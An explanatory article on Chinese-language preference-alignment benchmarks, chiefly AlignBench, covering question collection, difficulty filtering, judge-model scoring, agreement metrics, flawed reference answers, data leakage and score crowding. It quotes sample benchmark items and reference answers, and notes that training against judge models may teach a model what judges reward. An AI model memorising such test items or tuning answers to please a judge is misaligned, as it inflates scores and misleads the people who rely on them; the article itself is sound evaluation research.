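# Benchmarks for Chinese-language preference alignment of language models

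## What these benchmarks measure and why Chinese needed its own

Benchmarks for Chinese-language preference alignment are sets of test questions, each with a fixed scoring method. They estimate how well a language model's answers in Chinese match what people want, not just whether they are correct. Most therefore use open-ended questions, which the model answers in free text. The best documented is *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023), from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. According to the paper, the developers of ChatGLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi and Baichuan, all Chinese model families, have since adopted the benchmark.

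Suppose a user asks, in Chinese, for a WeChat message telling an older cousin that they will be away for work and can't attend her wedding next month. One model writes a single line saying that the user has a business trip and cannot attend. Another opens with the kinship term the user would actually say (*biaojie*, an older female cousin on the mother's side or through a father's sister), congratulates the couple, briefly gives the trip as the reason, and adds that a red envelope, the customary gift of cash, will follow. Both messages are accurate, so scoring them on accuracy alone would not separate them. Most people would probably rather send the second, but a user who had no plan to give money might find the red envelope presumptuous.

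Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, puts the idea formally. Let H(y) stand for how much a person values an answer y, and A(y) for how much the model does. The model is aligned with the person if it keeps the person's order of preference: whenever H(y₁) > H(y₂), also A(y₁) > A(y₂). Jiang measures misalignment as the average, over pairs of answers, of

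|[H(y₁) − H(y₂)] − [A(y₁) − A(y₂)]|.

The definition and the measure can give different results. If the person values the two wedding messages at 9 and 6, and the model values them at 0.8 and 0.3, both rank the messages in the same order, but the formula still gives 2.5, simply because the scales differ. The benchmarks mostly check order and correlation, which are less sensitive to scale. Testers also can't observe A(y) from outside an ordinary chat model, so they take the answer the model writes and try to estimate H for it.

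### What exam scores leave out

The better-known Chinese tests of 2023 were exams. *C-EVAL*, by Huang, Bai and colleagues, has 13,948 multiple-choice questions from 52 disciplines, at levels from middle school to professional qualifications. Each question has four options and one right answer. The score is the percentage correct, so random guessing earns about 25%. CMMLU, a similar test from the same year, has 11,528 questions in the same format. Huang and colleagues chose multiple choice because accuracy is a clear measure and, in their view, a good proxy for a model's more advanced abilities. The format is reasonable for testing knowledge of law or chemistry, but it doesn't suit a task like the wedding message.

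Liu and colleagues go further and argue that exam tests can hardly distinguish an aligned model from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. C-Eval's results offer some support. Chinese-LLaMA-13B is a base model, and Chinese-Alpaca-13B is the same model after training on instructions. With no worked examples in the prompt, the base model scored 29.6% and the trained one 30.9%. With five examples, the base model scored higher, at 33.3% against 26.7%. But all four scores are so close to the guessing rate that the exam may have been too hard to reveal a difference between models of this size.

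English results show more clearly that exam scores can miss differences in how well models answer open-ended questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports several models' scores on MMLU, the English exam that C-Eval and CMMLU resemble, and on MT-Bench, the paper's own set of open-ended questions, where OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. The base model LLaMA-13B got 47.0% on MMLU, and Alpaca-13B, a version of it trained to follow instructions, got 48.1%. On MT-Bench they scored 2.61 and 4.53. In an example of how such a gap arises, LLaMA-13B and a chat model, Vicuna-13B, both correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds. When asked next for three ways this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B explained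 effects on borrowing costs, prices and jobs.

In the same experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 good conversations and another on roughly 77 times as much text. The models' MT-Bench scores were almost identical, at 5.95 and 6.00, but the second scored 47.1% on MMLU, against 37.3% for the first and 35.2% for the base model. Exam scores therefore do reflect heavy chat training, but they miss how a small amount of it changes people's experience of the answers.

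An exam that lets the model write freely is not necessarily a preference test. *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models* (2023) introduced CG-Eval, with 11,000 questions that call for definitions, short answers and calculations. Automatic metrics compare the definitions and short answers with a reference text, and the questions still cover exam subjects such as medical licensing and accountancy. Zheng and colleagues call text-similarity metrics ineffective for open-ended questions, where two good answers, such as two wedding messages, may share hardly any wording.

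### Judge models and reward models

People can judge such answers, but doing so takes time and money. The usual substitute is a judge model, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the typical set-up, in which the judge applies written criteria such as correctness, relevance, coherence and whether the answer follows the instruction. Human preferences remain an important reference for checking the judge.

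A judge can work in two main ways. In pointwise grading, it sees one answer at a time and scores it on a fixed scale, say 7 out of 10 for the longer wedding message. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that pointwise grading may miss small differences, and that its scores are likely to shift more when the judge changes. But comparing every model with every other takes many more judgments. The 17 models in AlignBench's first ranking form 136 pairs, which would require 92,888 comparisons over the benchmark's 683 questions, against 11,611 pointwise grades. A tester can avoid most of these comparisons by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, though the results then depend on the choice of opponent.

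Either method can give the judge a checked answer, called a reference answer, to compare replies against. The reference determines what is correct for a mathematics problem, but it is only one of many good replies to the wedding message request, and a judge that relies on it too heavily will mark down a different reply that is equally good.

A reward model does a related job at a different stage. It gives an answer a preference score, usually so that developers can train another model to write answers that score higher. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, trained one for Chinese with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

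P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73% that a person prefers the first. Training adjusts the scores until the answers people chose tend to come out ahead. An error in a reward model matters more than an error in a leaderboard, because the next model learns from it. The line between the two kinds of scorer is not sharp either, since a general chat model such as GPT-4o can also serve as a reward model if someone prompts it to compare answers.

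### Measuring whether a judge agrees with people

Trust in a judge model depends on how often it agrees with human raters, and there are several ways to measure that agreement. The invented scores below cover three models and two questions. The human rater uses a scale of 1 to 5 and the judge model a scale of 1 to 10, as in AlignBench's own check of agreement.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
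| Wedding message: person | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Wedding message: judge | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Advice on a lease: person | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Advice on a lease: judge | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Average: person | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Average: judge | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Sample-level correlation measures how closely judge and human scores agree on individual questions. It uses Pearson's coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one set falls along a straight line as the other rises. Across the three wedding messages the coefficient is 0.76 rather than 1, because the judge puts Y above X and the person does not. For the lease question it is 0.50, and the sample-level correlation is the average of the two, 0.63.

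System-level correlation applies the same coefficient to the models' average scores. Here the judge's averages are exactly double the person's, so the correlation is 1.00. The judge underrated X on one question and overrated it on the other, and the mistakes cancelled out in the average.

Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs, excluding ties, that the judge and the person rank in the same order. The table has six pairs, three for each question. The judge reverses X and Y on both questions, so it agrees with the person on four of the six pairs, or 67%. Random guessing would average 50%.

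Real figures show the same spread. For the judging method that AlignBench adopted, Liu and colleagues report a sample-level correlation of 0.638, a system-level correlation of 0.998 and pairwise agreement of 75.3%, based on 400 questions and eight models. The system-level correlation is the least informative of the three, because the models ranged from GPT-4 down to a small Chinese adaptation of Llama 2 and almost any sensible judge would put them in roughly the right order. Models of similar quality are harder to rank. In English, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were nearly equal, and close to 100% when one was far better.

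100% is not a realistic target either, because people disagree with each other. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, two human raters picked the same winner in 81% of the cases where neither declared a tie. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models through large-scale voting, in which users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses this ranking as its standard of human preference, but warns that the site's data collection is opaque and possibly biased.

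### The gap in 2023

By mid-2023, two widely cited preference benchmarks used judge models: MT-Bench, with 80 questions, and AlpacaEval, with 805. Both were only in English. Huang and colleagues had already argued that even a flawless translation of English exams leaves out what Chinese users most need a model to know, such as Chinese culture, history and law. The argument seems at least as strong for preferences. For example, a translated request to decline a wedding invitation would not reliably test whether a model picks the right Chinese word for a cousin or knows about red envelopes.

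AlignBench's first results suggest that models can rank differently when the questions are about Chinese language, culture and history. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 came first overall with 8.01 out of 10, while Baidu's ERNIE Bot 3.5 scored 6.14. In the category for Chinese language, culture and history, ERNIE Bot led by 7.60 to 7.33. That category has only 58 questions, so ERNIE Bot's lead could be noise, but GPT-4 clearly did not keep its overall lead of nearly two points there.

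Zheng and colleagues had tested how well GPT-4's judgments agreed with people's in English, but it was also unclear whether the result held in Chinese. In *CValues*, a study from Alibaba, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) considered OpenAI's earlier models questionable evaluators on Chinese culture and policy, so they used human raters and multiple-choice questions instead.

*SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) addressed this gap four months before AlignBench, combining votes from Chinese users with open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 judged. It was the closest Chinese predecessor to AlignBench, but AlignBench's comparison with earlier benchmarks leaves it out. CheemsBench, a later benchmark by Wen and colleagues, tests the models that score assistants.

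| Benchmark | Year | Maker | Size | Kind of judgement | What is being tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE, user votes | 2023 | CLUE and Westlake University | About 9,900 votes | Users compare two anonymous answers | Assistants |
| SuperCLUE, open-ended questions | 2023 | CLUE and Westlake University | 600 questions | GPT-4 compares each answer with ChatGPT's | Assistants |
| AlignBench | 2023 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, with others | 683 questions | GPT-4 grades pointwise, with a reference answer | Assistants |
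| CheemsBench | 2025 | Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu | 2,492 questions, five answers each | People compare the answers, three at a time | Reward models, and chat models acting as judges |

Zhipu AI, which helped create AlignBench, has a stake in its results because it also develops ChatGLM, and several ChatGLM models appear in the ranking. Among the more specialised benchmarks, JudgerBench evaluates models that act as judges, and WritingPreferenceBench covers only creative writing.

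Chinese tests of values and safety, such as CValues and Flames, measure whether a model avoids harm and behaves responsibly when a question tries to lead it astray. A model can be helpful without being safe. In the CValues study, human raters judged only 77.8% of Ziya-LLaMA-13B's answers safe, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the model being "too helpful", since it offered suggestions even for illegal requests. Safety tests still overlap with preference benchmarks, as SuperCLUE has a safety category and CheemsBench takes some of its questions from Flames, though AlignBench excludes sensitive questions.

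## How test questions are collected and sorted into categories

For AlignBench, Liu and colleagues drew mainly on situations from an online chat service and on hard problems that researchers wrote. Either source alone would have drawbacks, because researchers tend to write questions about what interests them, and chat logs are full of messages that are trivial, unclear or private.

The paper doesn't name the chat service, but an appendix calls it "our" chat service and many of the authors worked or interned at Zhipu AI, so it was probably Zhipu's own assistant. The paper also doesn't give the number of questions from each source, or make clear whether the chat-service questions keep users' own words or only imitate the kinds of questions users asked. If they are imitations, the benchmark covers real topics but perhaps not the way people type.

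Every candidate question had to meet four requirements. It had to set a specific task, so the words "Spring Festival" alone would fail, but a request for a Spring Festival greeting to a landlord could pass. It also had to be clear and fluent, hard for most models, and safe, avoiding sensitive subjects.

These rules make answers easier to grade but the questions less realistic. Real users leave out details, mistype and change their minds mid-sentence. Part of an assistant's job is to work out what they meant, or to ask, and tidy questions can't test that. The safety rule excludes another difficult part of the job, deciding how far to help when a request could cause harm.

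### Drafting and checking the reference answers

Liu and colleagues first asked human annotators to write the reference answers from scratch, but the annotators struggled because the questions were hard and varied. So GPT-4 drafted each answer, and the annotators reviewed, corrected and improved it.

For questions that depend on knowledge, the annotators also had to search the web and record the address and a quotation for each source they used. Liu and colleagues report that 66.5% of the questions are of this kind. Five of AlignBench's eight categories (Professional Knowledge, Mathematics, Logical Reasoning, Fundamental Language Ability and Advanced Chinese Understanding) together contain 454 of the 683 questions, which is also 66.5%. Liu and colleagues therefore seem to have labelled whole categories "knowledge-intensive" rather than individual questions. The other three categories cover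 writing, role play and requests for advice or opinions.

One published example is the question of whether the soprano clarinet and the soprano saxophone are in the same key. As evidence, the annotator quotes two passages from Baidu Baike, a user-edited online encyclopedia. One lists clarinets in B flat, A and C, and the other gives B flat for the soprano saxophone. Liu and colleagues use these passages to derive the reference answer that the keys are different.

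The quotations support the facts, but the verdict is debatable. The B flat clarinet is by far the most common, so a model could reasonably answer that the two instruments are usually in the same key, but it would probably lose marks for this. Quotations like these are more useful for catching invented facts than for catching a questionable reading of the question.

Starting from GPT-4's drafts has a subtler drawback, because someone who edits a fluent text usually keeps its structure, length and general approach, and changes what is wrong. This hardly matters in mathematics, but an edited letter or piece of advice is still GPT-4's idea of a good reply with the mistakes removed, which may differ from what a Chinese writer would have written from scratch. The problem could be worst for questions about Chinese culture, since Liu and colleagues say that GPT-4 would get many of these wrong without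 special training in Chinese.

### Removing the easier half

In the last step, Liu and colleagues filtered the remaining questions by difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, Zhipu's ChatGLM and iFlytek's SparkDesk answered every question, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Liu and colleagues averaged the three scores for each question and discarded the half of the questions with the highest averages. If they made no later cuts, there were about 1,366 questions before this step.

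The purpose was to distinguish between strong models, since a question that every model answers well doesn't help rank them. But choosing questions that particular models failed puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose two models are equally good, and each gives a good answer to a random half of the questions. If a tester keeps only the questions that the first model got wrong, it will score 0% on the new test, while the second will still score about 50%.

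The effect in AlignBench must be much milder, because the filter used an average over three models, many questions are hard for all of them, and a model may do better when it answers a second time. Still, the filter disadvantages GPT-3.5-turbo, ChatGLM and SparkDesk, and favours any model that fails on different questions. In the first ranking, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.08 and SparkDesk 5.74, against 7.53 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. That version helped to run the filter but was not one of the models it tested. GPT-4 was clearly the stronger model, but the filter may have widened the gap.

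### The eight categories

Liu and colleagues studied what users of the chat service asked for and grouped the requests into eight categories, each with subcategories. In the table below, the bead problem and the clarinet question come from AlignBench, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Category | Questions | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Language Ability | 68 | Commonsense knowledge, reading comprehension, translation, text classification, information extraction | List every person and date in this news item |
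| Advanced Chinese Understanding | 58 | Characters, culture | Solve a riddle about how a character is written |
| Open-ended Questions | 38 | Opinions, suggestions | Should I end my lease early? |
| Writing Ability | 75 | Practical, creative, professional, custom | Tell my cousin I can't come to her wedding |
| Logical Reasoning | 92 | Proof, reasoning | Only one of these three people is telling the truth. Who is it? |
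| Mathematics | 112 | Elementary, advanced, applied | Beads repeat in the order two red, three green, four yellow. What colour is the 600th? |
| Task-oriented Role Play | 116 | Celebrity, emotional, entertainment, functional, daily life | Interview me for an accounting job |
| Professional Knowledge | 124 | Thirteen named subjects, from physics to law and music, and "others" | Are the soprano clarinet and soprano saxophone in the same key? |

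The bead problem shows roughly how hard the easier mathematics questions are. The pattern repeats every nine beads, and 600 beads make 66 full patterns plus six beads, so the 600th bead is yellow, like the sixth. The harder questions include calculus, linear algebra and proofs.

Some category names are misleading. Open-ended Questions covers only requests for opinions and suggestions, although models answer every question in the benchmark in free text. These requests are perhaps the purest test of preference in the set, because they usually have no correct answer. They are also the smallest category, with 38 questions, even though Liu and colleagues describe such requests as a common use of language models.

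The difficulty filter may explain this. The 17 models in the first ranking averaged 6.85 on Open-ended Questions and only 4.29 on Mathematics. Those averages cover only the questions that passed the filter, but if the original pool followed the same pattern, dropping the highest-scoring half would have removed far more open-ended questions than mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues describe the filtering before the sorting into categories and do not mention filtering each category separately. The counts therefore show which requests the three models of 2023 handled badly rather than what users ask for.

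The counts also limit how finely anyone can break down the results. Professional Knowledge is the largest category, but its 124 questions are spread over 14 subcategories, an average of about nine each, so a model's score in law or chemistry alone would be very unreliable.

### What a translated question could not test

The Advanced Chinese Understanding category most clearly justifies a benchmark written in Chinese. One of its two subcategories covers Chinese characters and phrases, including how characters are structured and what they mean in context. The other covers implied meaning, humour, sarcasm, idioms, culture and history.

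A traditional riddle shows why translating a question about characters would make it unanswerable. The clue is "bite off the ox's tail in one mouthful", and the answer is a single character. The solver cuts off the stroke that sticks out at the bottom of 牛, "ox", and puts 口, "mouth", underneath to get 告, "to tell". The English words of the clue don't lead to any answer. The task can also be awkward for a language model that reads characters as whole units, because it never sees their strokes and has to know from other text how they are built.

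Cultural questions can also fail in translation when they depend on a pun, because explaining the pun in the question gives away the answer. For example, a colleague asked how a delayed project is going might reply, "A nephew carrying a lantern," meaning that nothing has changed. The nephew is lighting the way for his mother's brother, and "lighting up uncle" (*zhao jiu*) sounds the same in Chinese as "just as before".

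Advanced Chinese Understanding seems to measure something the overall score does not. In the first ranking, GPT-3.5-turbo came fifth of the 17 models overall but ninth in this category, with 5.81. The models that overtook it included Qwen-14B-Chat, with 6.36, and Baichuan2-13B-Chat, with 6.05, two fairly small Chinese models that anyone could download. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese models had seen more and better training examples about Chinese culture. With 58 questions, the gap between 5.81 and 6.05 could easily be chance, but the pattern is consistent with ERNIE Bot's lead over GPT-4 in the same category.

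Advanced Chinese Understanding mostly tests knowledge. AlignBench treats its questions as factual or explanatory, with references that annotators could check. The wedding message calls for a different kind of cultural judgement, and AlignBench would put it under Writing Ability. A model could know the history of red envelopes and still write a message that embarrasses the sender, so its score for Advanced Chinese Understanding is a poor guide to whether it has good manners in Chinese.

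### Needs that the categories leave out

Other Chinese benchmarks sort their questions differently. CheemsBench, which tests reward models, groups its questions first by source, separating instructions from people from prompts in open datasets. This helps developers check whether a reward model does well on prompts like those in public training data but worse on fresh requests. Grouping by source is less useful for finding out which kinds of task need work.

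CRBench is another human-annotated benchmark for Chinese reward models. It accompanies a preference dataset with six domains: chat, code, mathematics, logic, novels and role play. These overlap heavily with AlignBench's categories, but they include code and lack a specific domain for Chinese characters and culture, so a reward model could do well in all six and still misjudge answers to the ox riddle.

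AlignBench covers programming only through computer science, one of the 14 subcategories of Professional Knowledge. The judge reads answers without running any code, which is adequate for a question about how a sorting algorithm works but can miss a program that looks right and crashes when run.

The test questions also include no long documents, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. None involves, for example, finding the unusual clauses in a forty-page contract. This omission was easier to defend in 2023, when many models could take in only a few pages. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes training its models on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments), which is enough for a contract that long.

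AlignBench also has no multi-turn conversations. Each item in the data file that Liu and colleagues released has one question and one reference answer, so a model never gets a follow-up request, such as to shorten its answer or leave out a detail. MT-Bench, whose judging method AlignBench adapted, includes follow-up questions. The gap is most visible in role play, where the entertainment subcategory includes games between the user and the model, but the model can make only its opening move because it replies once.

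These three benchmarks all assess a finished piece of text. None of them tests a model as an agent either, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A user who asks an agent to book a train cares whether the ticket is right, whether the agent checked before paying, and how many times it interrupted to ask something. The Qwen team measures agent tasks with other benchmarks and lists AlignBench under alignment, alongside tests of writing and instruction following. This division seems sensible, as long as nobody treats the alignment score as a summary of how useful the model is.

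### Wrong and incomplete reference answers

While checking the reference answers, Liu and colleagues found several that were wrong. One question asked which country bordering China has the highest GDP. The reference answer was Japan, which has no land border with China. A model correctly answered India, but GPT-4, acting as judge, marked this as a clear factual error because it contradicted the reference. When asked the question directly, GPT-4 also answered India.

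So the judge, GPT-4, had the knowledge to catch the mistake but did not. Liu and colleagues suspect that alignment training may be part of the cause, because it can make a model less inclined to correct what users tell it. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 roughly followed its instructions, which call the reference a high-quality answer and ask the judge to look for shortcomings compared with it. Either way, the judge provides little protection against a bad reference, so references have to be checked beforehand.

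A reference can also be correct but too short. Another question asked when the modern Olympic Games began, and the reference was only "1896". The model gave the correct year and added that more than thirty countries took part. According to Liu and colleagues, the true number was 13. The judge had nothing to check the claim against, praised the extra background and gave the answer 9 out of 10. The reference itself counts as an 8 on AlignBench's scale, so the false detail may have helped the answer score higher than the reference.

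The difficulty filter could have made wrong references more common. If a reference is wrong, correct answers get low scores, and the question looks hard. Suppose 5% of the original pool had wrong references and all three filter models answered those questions correctly. If GPT-4 marked every answer down, all of these questions would fall in the half that survived, and their share would double to 10%. This could only happen if GPT-4 used the references during filtering. Liu and colleagues don't say so explicitly, but they describe the references before they describe the filter, and they say that GPT-4 generally graded with references. They don't estimate how many errors remained in the released set.

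Version 1.1 tried to address the problem with manual corrections and source evidence for factual answers, according to SourcePulse's *AlignBench by THUDM*, a summary on a site that tracks software. The first release described only five fields for each item: a number, the category, the subcategory, the question and the reference. The added evidence lets outsiders check disputed answers, which is probably as useful as the corrections.

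Correcting a reference can raise the score of a model that had answered India and lower the score of one that made the same mistake as the old reference. Scores on version 1.1 therefore aren't directly comparable with those from the 2023 ranking, and some of the progress a developer reports between the two may come from the corrections. Papers don't always state which version they used. *Qwen3 Technical Report* specifies version 1.1, but *TaP* (2025), a study of how to generate preference data automatically, labels its results table simply "Alignbench".

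### Ageing questions and leaks

Version 1.1 improved the answers, but the questions are still ones that were hard for three models from 2023, whose weaknesses were partly specific to that time. Chinese models were then especially poor at mathematics and logic. ChatGLM-turbo, for instance, averaged 7.49 on the six language categories and only 5.00 on the two reasoning categories. A filter run today with current models would probably keep few of the arithmetic puzzles and more questions of other kinds, perhaps ones that involve long documents or requests on which good judges disagree.

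Facts also go out of date. A reference answer about the law needs updating when the law changes, and one about the largest economy bordering China could change with the economic figures. If the reference answer is outdated, a model with newer knowledge may lose marks for a correct answer, as in the Japan case.

Another risk is that the questions and answers leak into training data. The project's public repository dates from November 2023 and contains the questions and reference answers. Liu and colleagues also published the models' answers. Anyone can therefore rerun the test, but a developer who gathers text from the web can also collect the answers unintentionally. The Qwen team trained its 2025 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and at that scale it is difficult to rule out a copy of a small public file.

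A leak would distort scores more in some categories than in others. In mathematics, a model that has memorised the reference answer can give the right result without being able to solve a similar problem. Memorising helps less in writing. Under AlignBench's rules, an answer close to the reference should get 7 or 8, so a model that recited every reference would score about 8. The best models of 2025 scored close to 9, so recitation alone can't explain their results, although it could have contributed.

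Developers can also end up fitting a model to a test's scoring method without having seen its questions. For part of the new model's training, the Qwen team supplied a reference answer for each question and had an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, score the new model's replies against it, so the new model learned to produce replies that scored well. This is a reasonable way to train an assistant, and the report does not suggest that AlignBench questions were used. But the method closely resembles AlignBench's, so some of the gain on AlignBench may come from learning what judge models reward, and users might not notice that part of the gain.

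### Whether AlignBench still separates models

Developers were still using AlignBench in May 2025, when *Qwen3 Technical Report* gave version 1.1 scores for the Qwen team's own models and many competitors. The table below lists some of these scores alongside results on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. "Reasoning" marks models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

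| Model | Type | AlignBench v1.1 (out of 10) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 9.03 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Reasoning | 8.94 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Direct answer | 8.91 | 24.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | Reasoning | 8.86 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 8.76 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct answer | 8.64 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Direct answer | 8.42 | 7.6 |
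| Llama 4 Maverick | Direct answer | 7.97 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Direct answer | 7.89 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 6.74 | 56.3 |

The four leading reasoning models, from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek, now score within 0.27 points of each other on AlignBench, while the top four in its first ranking spanned 1.87 points. The two sets of scores come from different versions of the benchmark and possibly different judges, since the Qwen team's description of its tests does not name the judge. Even so, a change of that size is hard to explain by the version or the judge alone.

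A rough calculation shows how much of the remaining difference could be noise. Assume that a model's scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that two equally good models make unrelated errors. With 683 questions, the difference between their averages would then have a standard error of

1.5 × √(2 / 683) ≈ 0.08,

so chance alone would produce gaps of up to about 0.16 in 19 cases out of 20. Among the four leaders, neighbouring models are only 0.08 to 0.10 apart. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 is probably real, but the order in between is not something to rely on. The true margin could be larger or smaller, since the 1.5 is a guess and models tend to find the same questions hard.

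The two rows for Qwen3-235B-A22B compare the same model with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised its AIME result from 24.7% to 81.5%, but its AlignBench score by only 0.03. Mathematics and Logical Reasoning make up 204 of AlignBench's questions, so the score should have risen more if those questions were still difficult. The model probably already solved most of them without the extra reasoning. Problems like the string of beads were hard enough for the models of 2023, but today's developers can learn very little from them.

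The scale also contributes to the crowding of scores near the top. The reference answer, which GPT-4 drafted and people improved, counts as an 8, so an average of 8.9 means that the judge rated the typical answer above it. That leaves only 1.1 points at the top of the scale, and the judge has to score how much better than the reference each answer is without an example of a 9 or a 10.

AlignBench is still useful lower in the score range. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, beat every direct-answer model in the table on the AIME but came last on AlignBench by more than a point. It also did poorly on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, scoring 60.6 against 95.6 for the Qwen3 model in reasoning mode. AlignBench can therefore identify a model that is good at mathematics but much less good at answering people in Chinese, which is the kind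 of difference it was designed to detect.

Small models' scores are more spread out. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives Llama 3.1 8B 6.01 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 7.27, well below the leaders, so researchers who train models of this size still have reason to use the benchmark. In *TaP*, published in June 2025, GPT-4o graded several models trained on different instruction datasets. After training on Infinity-Instruct, one of these datasets, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 5.12 and the 14-billion-parameter one 5.48.

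The Qwen team's finished version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored more than two points higher than the version in *TaP*. Better training may explain most of the gap, but its size is not very informative because the judge, and perhaps the version of the benchmark, also differed. Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable.

These results date from the first half of 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Today's best models would probably score at least as close together, and a new AlignBench score from a leading developer would mainly confirm that its model has no serious weakness in ordinary Chinese requests. Someone would have to rerun the difficulty filter with current models to separate the strongest ones again. Liu and colleagues designed their pipeline to let them keep adding questions, but SourcePulse mentions only corrections and evidence in version 1.1 and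 still gives the total as 683.

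## How a judge model scores a Chinese answer

AlignBench grades an answer by sending its judge model, GPT-4, a long prompt in Chinese. The prompt contains the user's question, the type of question, the reference answer and the answer to be scored. It also defines the qualities that GPT-4 should assess, which Liu and colleagues call dimensions. It refers to the tested model only as "the AI assistant", so GPT-4 could guess which model it is only from the answer itself.

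GPT-4 replies with a written analysis, a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each dimension, and an overall score from 1 to 10.

### One answer from start to finish

Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with a question from the Logical Reasoning category. The user writes that if only yesterday were tomorrow, today would be Friday, and asks what day it might really be. The reference answer starts from the imagined Friday, which would make yesterday Thursday. That Thursday is really tomorrow, so today is Wednesday. The tested model replied that the answer depended on the context and that it lacked enough information.

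Because this is a reasoning question, the prompt lists four dimensions:

- Correctness: the answer is accurate and relies on trustworthy facts.
- User satisfaction: it serves the purpose of the question and responds to all of it.
- Logical coherence: its parts fit together without contradiction.
- Completeness: it gives enough detail and omits nothing important.

The prompt also requires GPT-4 to first compare the answer with the reference and explain where the answer falls short, then discuss and score each dimension, and finally give an overall score. It instructs GPT-4 to be as strict as possible and to base the overall score mainly on correctness and user satisfaction, but it includes no formula for combining the dimensions.

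In this case GPT-4 wrote that the model had mistaken a logic puzzle for a question that needed context. It gave 1 each for correctness, user satisfaction and completeness, 3 for logical coherence, and an overall score of 2. The scores come at the end in a fixed format that a program can read.

The puzzle has a second solution. A reader could take the real yesterday to be the imagined tomorrow, which is a Saturday, so today would be Sunday. The ideal reply would give both days. The tested model explained none of this, so a low score still seems fair. But a model that answered "Sunday" with sound reasoning would probably have got a low score too, because the reference answer is Wednesday.

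### Different dimensions for writing and for logic

Every question type includes correctness and user satisfaction. The other dimensions vary.

| Question type | AlignBench categories | Additional dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and explanatory | Fundamental Language Ability, Advanced Chinese Understanding, Professional Knowledge | Clarity, completeness |
| Logical reasoning | Logical Reasoning, Mathematics | Logical coherence, completeness |
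| Generative | Writing Ability, Task-oriented Role Play | Logical coherence, creativity, richness |
| Recommendation | Open-ended Questions | Fairness and responsibility, creativity |

Translation is an exception. It belongs to Fundamental Language Ability, but GPT-4 grades it as a generative task because it calls for some creativity.

Liu and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to judge every task by the same criteria, since creativity matters in a story and coherence matters in a proof. The prompt they adapted from MT-Bench gave GPT-4 the same criteria for every task, even arithmetic: correctness, helpfulness, relevance, depth, innovation and level of detail.

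The new dimensions fit some tasks better than others. For the wedding message, GPT-4 would score correctness, user satisfaction, logical coherence, creativity and richness. None of these specifically covers tone or manners, so GPT-4 would have to score the choice of word for "cousin" under one of these broader headings. The definition of richness mentions depth, detailed explanations and examples, which suits an essay better than a short WeChat message. A judge that followed it closely could reward a message that was too long for the occasion.

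Some dimensions also separate models much better than others. Among the 17 models in the first ranking, the top model averaged 9.25 for logical coherence and the lowest-ranked averaged 6.77. For user satisfaction, they averaged 8.03 and 3.29. A wrong answer can still be logically coherent, so it makes sense for correctness and user satisfaction to largely determine the overall score.

Liu and colleagues use a calculus problem to show what scoring separate dimensions can achieve. The problem asks for the integral of xⁿ from 0 to 1 for any positive whole number n, which is 1/(n + 1). A model worked through the cases from n = 1 to n = 5, guessed a general formula equivalent to 1/n, and added a faulty proof. With the adapted MT-Bench prompt, GPT-4 praised the approach, called the wrong formula a small error and scored the answer 7. With AlignBench's full prompt, GPT-4 scored it 2 for correctness,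 2 for user satisfaction, 6 for logical coherence, 2 for completeness and 3 overall.

The second grade is much more reasonable, but the dimensions may not be the only reason. The full prompt also requires an overall score of 1 or 2 for any answer with a serious factual error, which would have lowered the score anyway. GPT-4 gave a 3, one point above that limit. Its 6 for coherence was also generous, because the model being graded had calculated 1/3 for n = 2, while its own formula gives 1/2, and the definition of coherence specifically mentions such contradictions.

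The tested model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, also depends on the question's category. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1 for factual and reasoning questions, and to 0.7 for writing, role play and Open-ended Questions to encourage longer and more varied answers. A model's writing score therefore depends more on luck, since another attempt at the same question could produce quite a different text.

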